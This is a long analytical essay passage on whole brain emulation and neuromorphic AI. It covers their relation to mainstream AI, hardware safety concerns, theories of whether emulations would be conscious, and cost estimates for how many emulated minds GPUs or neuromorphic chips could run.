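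Recent advances owe much less to the brain. Backpropagation has no clear biological counterpart. The transformer spread partly because it can process all the words of a training text in parallel, which suits GPUs but isn't how people read. Most of the progress since then has come from more computing power, more data and better training methods. In reinforcement learning, ideas have also passed from AI to neuroscience. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that the activity of dopamine neurons closely resembled the error signal in an existing learning algorithm.

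Despite this record, the brain may still have something to offer. Neuroscientists still don't know how it learns so much from so little experience, so AI developers have had no finished theory to borrow, though they haven't needed one. The LessWrong user djbinder argues in the essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* that the brain may be a poor template anyway. Evolution had to work with slow chemical signals, and much of the brain handles tasks unrelated to abstract thought. An engineer who copied its organisation closely would copy those limitations too.

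Neuromorphic AI would have to do more than save electricity to overtake conventional AI. GPUs, software and most researchers' skills suit the existing methods, so a new approach has to be good enough to justify replacing them. Even if brain-like methods never had a fair trial because they lost the hardware lottery, they are now many years and many billions of dollars behind. If neuroscientists did discover a better learning rule, AI companies could try it on GPUs first, so the brain's principles might transform AI without creating much demand for neuromorphic chips.

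### Why partial understanding might be enough

Although this route trails conventional AI, it may still be ahead of emulation. An emulation has to reproduce every process that shapes a person's thoughts, and researchers will understand some of those processes decades before others because they are much easier to study. An AI developer can take what is useful from this partial knowledge and fill the gaps with ordinary machine learning. Filling the gaps in an emulation this way would produce a working mind that was no longer the same person.

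According to djbinder, an upload would need very accurate learning rules, because changing a single amino acid in one human enzyme measurably affects cognitive style, and common drugs alter memory and emotion. A neuromorphic AI would only need rules that make it learn well. Djbinder estimates that a million laboratory measurements of how neurons change with experience would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements an emulation would need, but the first million could reveal a principle that AI developers could use.

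The same reasoning appears in a report by the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, on a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, quotes its main recommendation, that humanity "should not accelerate WBE-related tech" (WBE is whole brain emulation). The tiebreaker was that accelerating emulation would, if anything, make superintelligence arrive sooner, which participants thought would lower the chance of a good outcome. They put that chance at roughly 14% if AI written from scratch came first. The report lists many shortcomings in how these opinions were gathered.

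People also attribute to this workshop an 85% probability that neuromorphic AI would come before emulation. The LessWrong discussion refers to the report's argument for that order but doesn't include the number or the question participants were asked. Participants might have been judging what would happen by default, or only what would happen if someone made a large effort to speed up emulation, and they might or might not have excluded futures in which AI written from scratch came before both. Because these questions have different answers, the 85% is weak evidence even of what a small group believed 15 years ago, and the argument for that order can't rely on it.

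One commenter in the discussion was unconvinced by the argument. He wrote that a model of a neuron might leave people about as far from brain-like AI as a transistor leaves them from other AI, because they would still have to work out how to put the parts together. Another replied that evolution has already optimised neurons for intelligence, that the brain shows one way to connect them, and that its simpler subsystems should be achievable before the whole brain. This reply is a strong objection to the claim that emulation would come first, since an emulator must model the same subsystems too.

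Emulation could still come first if researchers could copy a brain's structure and the behaviour of its cells without learning why the combination is intelligent, because they would then have little to pass on to AI developers. The fly models are slight evidence that this is possible, since a map and a few simple assumptions were enough to predict some responses. But those models can't learn, and an emulation would need the brain's learning rules to go on living as a person. AI developers want those rules most, and researchers would probably reveal them before completing such an emulation.

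### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

If partial results are useful to AI developers, money spent on emulation could bring advanced AI forward. Djbinder estimates that $100 million spent on emulation before AI reaches human level would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Djbinder reasons that neuroscience as a whole contributes little to AI progress, and that emulation projects are a small part of the relevant neuroscience. The estimate is a rough calculation from an appendix that djbinder says was mostly written by the AI model Claude.

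Djbinder puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, so $100 million pays for ten weeks of the field's work. If emulation research were about as useful to AI as the rest of the field, a one-day effect from that $100 million would mean that ten weeks of neuroscience move AI forward by a day, which seems reasonable given the past decade. The funding figure looks low, but a higher one would make the effect of an extra $100 million even smaller.

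An expected effect of one day could also come from a 1 in 365 chance of bringing advanced AI forward by a year, which is the possibility that worries people most. We can learn little about that chance from past neuroscience, because nobody has yet come close to understanding how the cortex learns. The estimate also covers only $100 million. Flourish alone has raised five times as much, and it is looking for ideas that improve AI rather than a way to copy people.

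The kind of research matters as well as the amount. Emulation requires a wiring diagram, which contains no learning rules for AI developers to borrow. Someone in the LessWrong discussion guessed that emulation offers more opportunities than AI safety does for work that wouldn't help the riskier kinds of AI. Eth argues that developing nanoscale neural probes, sensors that could record inside living brain tissue, should favour emulation, because emulation is unlikely without them and neuromorphic AI probably doesn't need them. But he adds that the probes would help neuroscience in general, including the parts that neuromorphic AI depends on.

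### Messy minds and self-assembling chips

Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three routes to human-level AI. Eth explains why with a J-shaped curve that plots expected safety against similarity to a human brain, with neuromorphic AI near the bottom. AI written from scratch is at the left end. Making a system more like a brain makes it messier, so developers find it harder to give it the values they want, and expected safety falls. Safety rises again only near the right end, where the system is almost a copy of a person, because the copy has inherited compassion and other human values.

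The left end of the curve looks less convincing now than in 2017. Eth compared neuromorphic AI with systems whose algorithms would be designed by programmers, but today's conventional models also come from training that nobody fully understands. They also learn from human writing, which gives them at least a detailed knowledge of human values. Neuromorphic AI may still be harder to inspect, particularly if it never stops learning, because it could then change after passing a safety test.

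Rager and Webster worry about the hardware itself, especially nanowire networks, which assemble themselves when someone puts a drop of liquid full of tiny wires on an insulating surface. The wires settle at random, so every device is different. Electrical signals can then form or break a thin metal filament where two wires cross, which changes the strength of that connection. They can also open or close gaps in the wires, which changes the wiring.

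That makes the networks hard to interpret. In reservoir computing, the usual method, engineers leave the random network unchanged, send signals through it and train only a simple program that reads the result. Such systems have recognised images and speech, but the network itself is a black box. Rager and Webster knew of no research on interpreting AI at the hardware level or on interpreting spike-based computing. They also point to a 97-page survey of neuromorphic computing that has only one paragraph on misaligned AI.

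They also worry about how the networks could be made. Ordinary chips require cleanrooms and extremely precise machines, which only a few companies have, so governments can keep track of them. Self-assembling networks tolerate impurities and might one day be made with a benchtop kit. If hobbyists could make powerful AI hardware at home, monitoring it would be much harder. Rager and Webster say they would be more concerned if such kits appeared, if the networks gained long-term memory, or if engineers learned to control how the wiring changes. When they wrote, the networks had mostly short-term memory, and no training method relied on the wires' own plasticity.

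They expect early devices to learn with help from a digital computer. In physics-aware training, the computer runs backpropagation on a model of the device, sends the device adjusted settings, measures what the device actually does and repeats. Researchers have used this technique to make crystals and microphones classify images and sounds. Relying on a digital computer would ease the oversight problem for a while, because anyone training a large network would still need a large conventional computer, which is easier to monitor than a drop of wires.

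It would also make such a machine poorly suited to running a large population of digital minds. Settings that work for one random arrangement of wires won't work for another, so the owner of a trained network couldn't simply load it onto a second device. Each device would need its own training, which would rule out the easy copying that makes large numbers of digital minds plausible.

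## Whether the hardware affects whether there is a mind

Some neuroscientists care about neuromorphic hardware because it may affect whether a system is conscious. In *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, Christof Koch claims that human-level consciousness "requires neuromorphic computer architectures". He thinks a conventional computer could in principle do everything a person does and still feel nothing. If he is right, uploads running on conventional computers might have no subjective experience, and moving them to neuromorphic chips might change that. Whether he is right depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

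### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists hold that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what the parts are made of. David Chalmers defends a precise version of this view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He describes a system by its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs. He argues that two systems have the same kind of experience if they match in enough detail to fix how they would behave. This requirement is close to the strict definition of an emulation, so on his view an accurate emulation of a conscious brain would be conscious on any hardware.

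Chalmers starts by supposing the opposite, that a silicon copy of his brain has the same organisation but no experience. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
2. They replace its neighbours one by one, until only chips are left. His behaviour never changes, because the organisation never does.
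3. He began with vivid experiences and ends with none, so somewhere along the way they either vanished suddenly or faded.
4. If they vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch all his experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If they faded, there is a halfway stage, a man Chalmers calls Joe, who sees dull pink where he once saw bright red. Joe still sincerely insists that the red is bright. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he feels.
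6. Both outcomes are implausible, so his experience probably never changed, and the silicon copy is conscious.

A variant considers the possibility that silicon changes experiences without removing them, so that the copy sees blue where the original sees red. If surgeons replaced the brain a tenth at a time, at least one step would have to change the colour enough to be noticeable. If they installed the silicon version of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between them, each flip would change the colour the person sees when looking at an apple. But the person would never notice, because the brain's processing would continue exactly as before.

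The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient goes blind and listens in horror as his own voice reports seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that the horror would be a new belief, but nothing in the brain's processing has changed that could correspond to it. This reply works against Searle, but not against someone who accepts that Joe is mistaken. Mogensen, in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, tries to avoid concluding that Joe is mistaken by assuming that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure, so experience needn't dim gradually as the chips go in. He calls his reliance on this assumption the greatest weakness of his response. Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved his principle, only to have shown that denying it has very implausible consequences.

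A brain with one chip per neuron resembles a neuromorphic machine more than a GPU, but Chalmers extends the argument to cover both. He imagines tiny people in place of the neurons. They gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one person does all the work. A processor simulating a brain works in much the same way.

### Integrated information theory

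Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, reject this extension. They begin with features of experience, such as its unity, and ask what kind of physical system could have them. They conclude that the system's parts must constrain one another's past and future states so tightly that any division of the system would lose something. Φ (phi) measures how much is lost in the division that loses the least. It is zero for a system whose two halves don't interact, and for a network in which signals travel only one way. Under IIT's exclusion rule, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

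According to integrated information theory, whether there is a mind depends on the machine, not the program it runs. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. Each transistor in a computer connects to only a few others, so they suspect that the machine would amount to many tiny units, each with next to no experience. In a note, they allow that a neuromorphic model of the human brain, built in hardware instead of running as software, might one day approach our level of consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) also accepts that a silicon brain could be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's.

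In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) calculated Φ, IIT's measure of consciousness, for systems small enough to make this feasible. In one example, four on-off units that feed back into one another have a Φ of 391.25, while a simple computer that reproduces their output has 117 units but a Φ below 6. However, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, point out that the two systems follow different algorithms, so many functionalists wouldn't call them equivalent. The comparison also relies on IIT's own measure, so it shows what the theory implies about computers without showing that the theory is true.

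Some evidence from brains supports IIT. The theory can explain why people can lose most of the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, without becoming less conscious, since the cerebellum's modules work largely independently of one another. It also inspired a test in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure the complexity of the response. Tononi and Koch report that complexity fell whenever people lost consciousness, in every individual tested by then. This is impressive, but the test doesn't measure Φ itself, and functionalists would also expect an unconscious brain to process information differently.

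Critics object that nobody could test what the theory implies about machines, because two machines could behave identically in every experiment even if one had a high Φ and the other had none. Tononi and Koch accept this, but reply that scientists often test a theory where they can and then extrapolate, as they did with black holes. Extrapolating from brains to computers is particularly risky, however, because in a brain the computation and the physical structure that carries it out change together, so experiments on people can't easily show which of them matters.

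Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that IIT's supporters impose a choice from outside when they treat transistors as the units of a computer, and that some combination of hardware elements might better describe the system's own organisation. They also note that the case against simulated minds depends on exclusion. Without it, an emulation could be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever was true of the transistors. Tononi and Koch defend exclusion by arguing that each of us has one stream of experience, not several overlapping ones. That is weak support, because each of several overlapping minds would presumably also seem to itself to be the only one.

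Hardware could matter even if IIT is wrong. Recurrent processing theory, for example, holds that seeing becomes conscious when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. Chandaria and colleagues describe two ways to read the theory. In the first, feedback in the program is enough, so a GPU could provide it. The second requires physical components to constrain one another in both directions, which probably rules out a GPU.

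### Whether neuromorphic chips would pass

Chandaria and colleagues think neuromorphic hardware is more likely to have the right physical structure, because they describe it as having no central clock and as combining memory and processing in the same components. That description fits some experimental devices better than the largest machines. SpiNNaker's neurons exist only in software. A Loihi 2 core stores its neurons' voltages in memory and uses the same circuits to update one neuron after another, while the whole machine advances in shared time steps.

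This is much like Chalmers's lone worker with his written records. By Tononi and Koch's reasoning, Loihi 2 may therefore break down into tiny units just as a GPU does, even though its memory is close to its processors, so a neuromorphic chip does not necessarily pass IIT's test.

Nobody can settle the matter by calculating Φ for a whole chip, because there are about 4×10^90 ways to divide even the worm's 302 neurons into two groups, and a chip has billions of transistors. The right scale is also uncertain. Tononi and Koch allow larger components to count as the units, and suggest that computers on the internet could in principle form a conscious system if connected in the right way. But IIT ties the content of an experience to the structure of the system that has it, so if the chips in a cluster formed such a system, its experience would reflect how the chips were connected, not the brain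 they were simulating.

A machine with a separate physical circuit for every neuron has a better chance of being conscious according to IIT. BrainScaleS comes closest among the machines described earlier, but matching the human brain's number of neurons would take about 22,000 copies of its first version, and even those might not have enough synapses. Engineers share circuits between neurons to save space, so the hardware most likely to be conscious under IIT is poorly suited to running many uploads cheaply.

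### Biological views

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In his account, a brain's most basic task is to keep its body alive. It constantly predicts internal conditions such as heart rate and blood glucose, and we experience these predictions as feelings and moods, which help to regulate the body. On this view, a neuromorphic chip that copies the brain's spikes might still not be conscious, because it has no body to keep alive.

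An emulation would probably have a simulated body, whose simulated glucose could run low. That may not be enough on this kind of view, because the machine itself would keep running as long as its owner paid for electricity. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, say that on such a view a conscious AI would need to be more like an artificial organism that had to work to stay in existence. A robot that had to find its own energy might come closer to that than any upload in a data centre, whichever chips the upload ran on.

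In a stricter version, living material itself matters. The philosopher Ned Block suggests that consciousness may require the brain's electrochemical machinery, in which cells release transmitters into the surrounding fluid. A chip can calculate how much transmitter a synapse has left, but it doesn't release any. Block cites comb jellies as evidence, because their nervous systems are almost entirely electrical during at least one stage of life. Such animals have not become strong candidates for consciousness, whereas some with electrochemical nervous systems have. This evidence is only suggestive, since the two lineages differ in many other ways.

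Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Kanai and Ma add that anyone who thinks biology is necessary should identify what it contributes, because another material might be able to do the same job. Block's position suggests the reply that functionalists can't assume consciousness depends on the brain's functions, because in humans those functions always occur together with the brain's biological mechanisms, and we don't know which of the two consciousness depends on. This is a good reason for doubt about digital minds, but not yet a reason to think they are impossible.

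### One upload on two machines

Suppose researchers make an accurate emulation of a volunteer and run it on a GPU cluster and on a neuromorphic machine. Both receive the same inputs and produce the same spikes, and both complain of a headache. The table separates two kinds of neuromorphic machine, because the difference matters to IIT:

| View | GPU cluster | Neuromorphic, shared circuits | Neuromorphic, one circuit per neuron |
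|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| IIT | Next to no experience | Probably next to no experience | Possibly as conscious as a person |
| Biological: life processes needed | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious unless it also maintains itself |
| Biological: living material needed | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Asking uploads whether they are conscious wouldn't settle whether the hardware matters, since they would give the same answers on either kind. If IIT is right, moving an upload from one-circuit-per-neuron hardware to GPUs would immediately end its experience without changing what it says. Chalmers would find this implausible. IIT's supporters can answer that nobody would be left to be mistaken, and Chalmers concedes that a system with no experience at all is less troubling than Joe, his example of someone whose experience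 has faded but who believes it hasn't. His argument is strongest against gradual fading, so it is weaker against a theory in which a whole mind can disappear at once.

### Counting the minds

Functionalists would say that a data centre running a million different uploads on GPUs held a million digital minds, while Seth and Block would say it held none. IIT's supporters would also say it held no human-like minds, though they might say it contained an enormous number of tiny units, each with almost no experience.

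Even functionalists would not count every file as a mind. Kanai and Ma say that a stored connectome doesn't qualify, because nothing is happening in it, and neither does a recording of a brain's activity, because it couldn't respond differently to different inputs. Identical copies are harder to count, because Chalmers's principle implies that two copies running in step have the same kind of experience but leaves open whether they are two minds or one.

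Someone unsure which view is right could weight each view's count by its probability. With 50% on functionalism, 20% on IIT and 30% on biological views (numbers chosen for illustration), the expected number of minds is 500,000 on GPUs and 700,000 on machines with a circuit for every neuron. The difference comes entirely from the 20% given to IIT, so people who find that theory unlikely have little reason to think that hardware matters. Neither average is close to the true number on any of these views, which is either about a million or about zero.

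Experts offer limited help in choosing the weights. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed experts, who considered brain simulations the most likely kind of computer system to support experience in principle, but people who take digital minds seriously were probably overrepresented. Chandaria and colleagues built a model that combines confidence in different theories with evidence about a particular system. For current language models, it gave probabilities of consciousness from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. An accurate emulation would satisfy functionalists much more easily than a language model does, but it would not resolve their disagreement with the other two camps.

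Market competition won't settle this question either. An upload would do the same work on any machine that ran it accurately, so an employer would have no commercial reason to pay extra for hardware on which the upload might be conscious.

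## How many emulated minds could be run

An employer who doesn't care which hardware an upload runs on will choose the cheapest, which at present is probably GPUs. In April 2026, djbinder estimated what this would cost once researchers know how to build an accurate emulation. Running one emulation would take the computing capacity of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. At the central figure of 20,000 and a rent of $2 per GPU per hour, that is $40,000 an hour. The emulation could think at most about five times as fast as a person. djbinder expected the world's AI chips to be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations.

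Two thousand emulated minds would be about the population of a large village. A vast population would require much better hardware, brain models that need much less computation, or both. The details behind the estimate come from an appendix that Claude mostly wrote, and several of them need checking.

### The chips for one emulation

The estimate adds long-term plasticity to the event-driven model with five compartments per neuron. The arithmetic alone would require only about 5,000 H100s, but memory is again the tighter limit because each has 80 gigabytes of fast memory.

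| What the chips must hold | Memory | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7×10^14 synapses at 32 bytes each | 5.4 PB | 68,000 |
| The same synapses, with many values stored in 16 bits | 3.5 PB | 44,000 |
| The same, without the weakest 40% or so of synapses | 2 PB | 25,000 |
| The same, without the weakest 70% or so | 1 PB | 12,500 |

Rounding down the last three rows gives djbinder's 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000. The central estimate therefore depends on discarding around 40% of the synapses. The argument is that a minority of synapses are much stronger than the rest, so the weakest may contribute little. Nobody has tested this in a realistic brain model, and discarding synapses is risky for an upload. Weak synapses can strengthen with use, so deleting them could remove some of the person's capacity to learn, and perhaps traces of old memories. If an upload needs all its synapses, it would take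 44,000 H100s, or about 56,000 if the variables that control learning need full 32-bit precision.

Other assumptions could matter even more. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human brain has 10^15 synapses, six times as many, which would require six times as many chips. With 100 compartments per neuron, the neurons' arithmetic alone would require about 46,000 H100s. Schons also arrives at 20,000 GPUs, but for a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons. The agreement with djbinder's estimate is weak confirmation in any case, because djbinder relied heavily on the 2025 report that Schons co-wrote.

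Copies of one person would need slightly less memory per mind than emulations of different people, because the copies could share one record of which neurons connect. By djbinder's estimate, that record takes up about a fifth of the memory. The rest stores the changing state of each synapse, which has to be kept separately for each copy.

### How fast an emulation could think

To run at N times human speed, the machine must finish each of the model's 0.1-millisecond steps in 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 GPUs, each one handles 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for everything else. At ten times human speed, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons.

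Memory traffic probably sets a tighter limit. djbinder allows 64 bytes of traffic for each spike that reaches a synapse, because the chip must read the synapse's state, change it and write it back. At one spike per second, and with 40% of the synapses gone, this comes to about 6 petabytes per second. In theory, 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes per second, but they reach only 10 to 30% of that when the data are scattered in memory, as they would be here. The emulation would therefore run at one to three times human speed. If neurons averaged four spikes per second, it would run slower than human speed.

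Even this assumes that communication between the GPUs is fast enough. The Fudan University team's human-scale model ran at 1/65 of real time at best, despite its much simpler neurons, and Schons attributes most of the slowdown to the connections between GPUs.

### How many chips there are

The figure of 40 million H100-equivalents comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold each year. Later sales estimates support it. The research group Epoch AI counted over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI found that the stock had tripled during 2025, so about 10 million of these were new. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since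 2024. At that rate, chipmakers would add 25 million in 2026 and bring the total to 40 million.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the largest AI data centres have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed total. This implies a higher estimate of 44 million worldwide by July, which may be too high because some of those centres were still under construction. A reasonable range for the end of 2026 is 40 to 60 million, enough to run 2,000 to 3,000 emulations at 20,000 H100s each, or 900 to 1,400 if they keep all their synapses. Using 1% of the chips, which djbinder already considers generous, would support a few dozen at most.

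However, an H100-equivalent is the wrong unit here because it measures processing speed, and the bottleneck for an emulation is memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the unit by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second on paper, which is 1,979 trillion for the H100. Epoch AI warns that chips also differ in memory, and that the conversion is most accurate for training AI models, where processing speed is usually the bottleneck. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but counts as only about 2.4 H100-equivalents. If every chip were a B300, the same number of H100-equivalents would hold about 50% more emulations.

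Newer chips may also perform better in practice than their processing speed suggests. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Emulations might benefit similarly, though not from improvements specific to language models.

None of these corrections raises the estimate from thousands of emulations to millions. If chip additions kept growing 2.5-fold per year, the stock would reach 1.6 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. Those chips would run only about 80,000 emulations, even if they did nothing else.

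### Minds per gigawatt

Available electricity gives a second way to estimate the population and makes it easier to compare GPUs with neuromorphic hardware. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity per year, an average of 3.4 terawatts.

| What runs | Power per mind | Minds per gigawatt | A million minds, as a share of world electricity |
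|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation on 20,000 GPUs | 14 MW | 70 | 4 times the supply |
| Emulation on Hala Point machines, at Intel's stated synapse capacity | 3.5 MW | 290 | All of it |
| The same, at a realistic synapse capacity | About 100 MW | 10 | 29 times the supply |
| AI with human abilities, at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, on one GPU | 700 W | 1.4 million | 0.02% |
| Hardware as efficient as a brain | 20 W | 50 million | 0.0006% |

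The first row assumes 20,000 chips per mind, each drawing the H100's 700 watts. That wattage seems about right, because the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. The range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per mind gives 36 to 140 minds per gigawatt.

The second row is much too optimistic, because Hala Point can't store that many independent synapses. At the 100 megawatts per mind calculated earlier, give or take a factor of three, a gigawatt could run between 3 and 30 minds, even with very simple neurons. Present neuromorphic machines would therefore support fewer emulations than GPUs would.

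The fourth row is for an AI that matches the brain's abilities without copying any particular brain. An H100 can reach 10^15 FLOP/s only on large matrix multiplications at low precision. On the irregular calculations of a spiking network, it reaches about 67 trillion FLOP/s, so each mind would need 15 chips and the number of minds per gigawatt would fall to 95,000. The row also leaves out memory. If the AI needed one byte for each of the brain's synapses, it would fill about 2,100 H100s, leaving fewer than 700 minds per gigawatt unless many copies could share the same stored values.

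The last row assumes that an emulation uses only as much power as a biological brain, with nothing added for cooling or for a simulated body and surroundings. At this efficiency, eight billion minds would use about 5% of the world's electricity. No other row supports the idea of running emulated people cheaply in such numbers, and no machine this efficient exists.

Sandberg remarked that choosing a number of operations for the brain and converting it into energy "will give you any answer you want". The table bears him out, since its highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of five million. But the rows aren't equally arbitrary. Each describes a different technology, and moving from one to the next requires specific inventions:

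- **From GPUs to 3.5 megawatts.** Hala Point's memory would have to become dense enough to hold over a hundred billion different synapses without using more power.
- **From 3.5 megawatts to 700 watts.** Someone would have to discover how to do what a brain does with much less computation and memory than a brain model needs. This is a problem for AI research, and the result would probably not be an emulation.
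- **From 700 watts to 20 watts.** For AI in general, this is a 35-fold gain in efficiency, which conventional chips might achieve. For an accurate emulation, the gain over today's GPUs would have to be 700,000-fold.

The estimated efficiency limit for conventional chips is about 200 times that of chips made in 2023. At that limit, an emulation would need 70 kilowatts if memory and wiring improved as much as arithmetic, so a gigawatt could run 14,000 minds. Going further would probably take new devices that store, adjust and apply a synapse's strength in one place, with dense three-dimensional wiring. A 700,000-fold gain would take 40 years if energy efficiency kept improving by 40% per year, and that trend would have to continue well past the limit for conventional chips.

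One possible shortcut is distillation, in which developers train a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. This might work well for predicting what a person would say in the next few seconds. To capture how the person's beliefs and memories change over months, the developers might have to run the full emulation for months or years to produce training data. At $40,000 an hour, one year at human speed would cost $350 million. If the emulation is conscious, they would also be putting someone through that year. The smaller network might reproduce only the person's behaviour, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation.

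### Wages and competing AI

djbinder puts the cost of a senior knowledge worker at about $200 an hour. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour and runs at one to five times human speed costs $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of thinking, or 40 to 200 times as much. This leaves out rest. If an emulated person worked eight hours a day and spent the other sixteen resting at the same speed, each hour of work would cost three times as much again.

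Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by about 30% per year. At that rate, costs would fall 40-fold in 14 years and 200-fold in 20, so emulations would match the $200 wage between about 2040 and 2046. Of the cost figures, this projection gives the best support for the view that emulations will become affordable in the 2040s. It assumes that memory gets cheaper as fast as processing does, although memory has improved more slowly in the past. It also assumes that human wages are the right benchmark for affordability.

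By then, employers could probably use AI instead of emulated people. A frontier AI model needs perhaps 8 to 16 H100s, so the 20,000 that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. If future models needed 100 GPUs each, the same hardware could still run 200 copies. At current prices, an AI can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person might take three hours and $120,000 of computing.

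These comparisons are only fair for work that emulations and AI can do equally well. An emulation might still be worth the money for a task that requires a particular person, such as continuing that person's relationships or deciding what they would have wanted, but few such tasks would be worth thousands of dollars an hour to a customer. Competition for chips could also keep their rental price high. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so anyone who used chips to run emulations would give up increasingly valuable AI work.

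### Why Hanson and Karnofsky expect vast populations

Hanson assumes the hardware is already cheap. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he points out that a company could train one emulation, or "em", as a lawyer and then make a billion copies. The company could copy the best person for the job, so a typical em would be as capable as the most capable humans. The economy might double every month.

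Competition between copies would drive down wages. Hanson expects the wage for each type of job to fall to the sum of

- the cost of the hardware that runs one em,
- the cost of training the original, divided by the number of copies, and
- whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

If an emulated mind is copied a billion times, the training cost per copy is almost zero. Employers keep adding copies as long as each one earns more than its hardware costs, so cheap hardware leads to a huge population living near subsistence. Most workers might be short-lived copies that work for eight hours and then end. Employers would then avoid paying for sixteen hours of rest, which would cut the hardware cost of each working hour by two thirds.

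By the same reasoning, the population would stay small at today's costs. If an em's hardware costs $40,000 an hour and its work is worth $1,000 an hour, an employer loses money on every copy. The population would grow only once an em cost less than its work was worth, and cheaper AI would reduce the value of that work.

Hanson ignored competition from AI because of what experienced AI researchers told him about progress in their own subfields. When he asked how far their subfields had come in the previous 20 years, they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries from start to finish. AI has since progressed far faster, so his scenario has lost one of its main supports.

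Hanson's assumption that running an em twice as fast costs twice as much also depends on the hardware. In his scenario, this lets retired ems live very cheaply at a thousandth of human speed, while a typical office worker might run at a thousand times human speed. When memory is the bottleneck, slowing an emulation down doesn't reduce the memory it needs. Its owner could move it to slower, cheaper storage, but at a cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 3.5 petabytes would cost $70,000 a month even if the emulation were paused. At a thousand times human speed, each step of the model would last 0.1 microseconds. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so it would be hard to exchange signals among 20,000 GPUs quickly enough. Hanson's fast ems would need much more compact machines, perhaps with a brain-like design.

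Holden Karnofsky argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) that a population of digital people could drive its own growth. Digital people could design better chips and solar panels, and direct robots to mine the materials and build the factories. The added computers could run more digital people, who could build still more computers. Digital people could also copy themselves hundreds of times to try different solutions to a problem, then make many copies of the most successful version. If they ran short of energy or metal on Earth, they could expand into space more easily than biological humans, because they could live wherever a computer can run.

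This feedback loop requires each emulation to earn more than its hardware costs. If an hour of subjective thinking is worth $200, an emulation running at five times human speed would produce $1,000 worth of work per hour on hardware that rents for $40,000 an hour, recovering a fortieth of the cost. Once the hardware became more than 40 times cheaper, the loop could start and the population might grow extremely fast, so present costs can't rule out a vast population later. But AI systems could take part in the same loop, and they would break even first if they did the same work on fewer chips. Karnofsky argues that advances in AI could quickly lead to digital people, which would put advanced AI before the population boom.

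### Why Rethink Priorities expects a billion digital minds

Shiller gives much larger numbers in his January 2026 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He writes in the summary that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. His median projections, based on demand, are 4.8 million in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050.

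Shiller counts AI systems that show enough of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. These systems are not emulations and need not have experiences. He scores each trait from 1 to 3, adds up the scores, squares the total and divides by 225 to get a "degree of mindedness" between 0 and 1. A virtual friend with a total of 14 scores 0.87. He chose observable traits because they are easier to predict than consciousness and because they affect how people will treat AI whether or not it feels anything.

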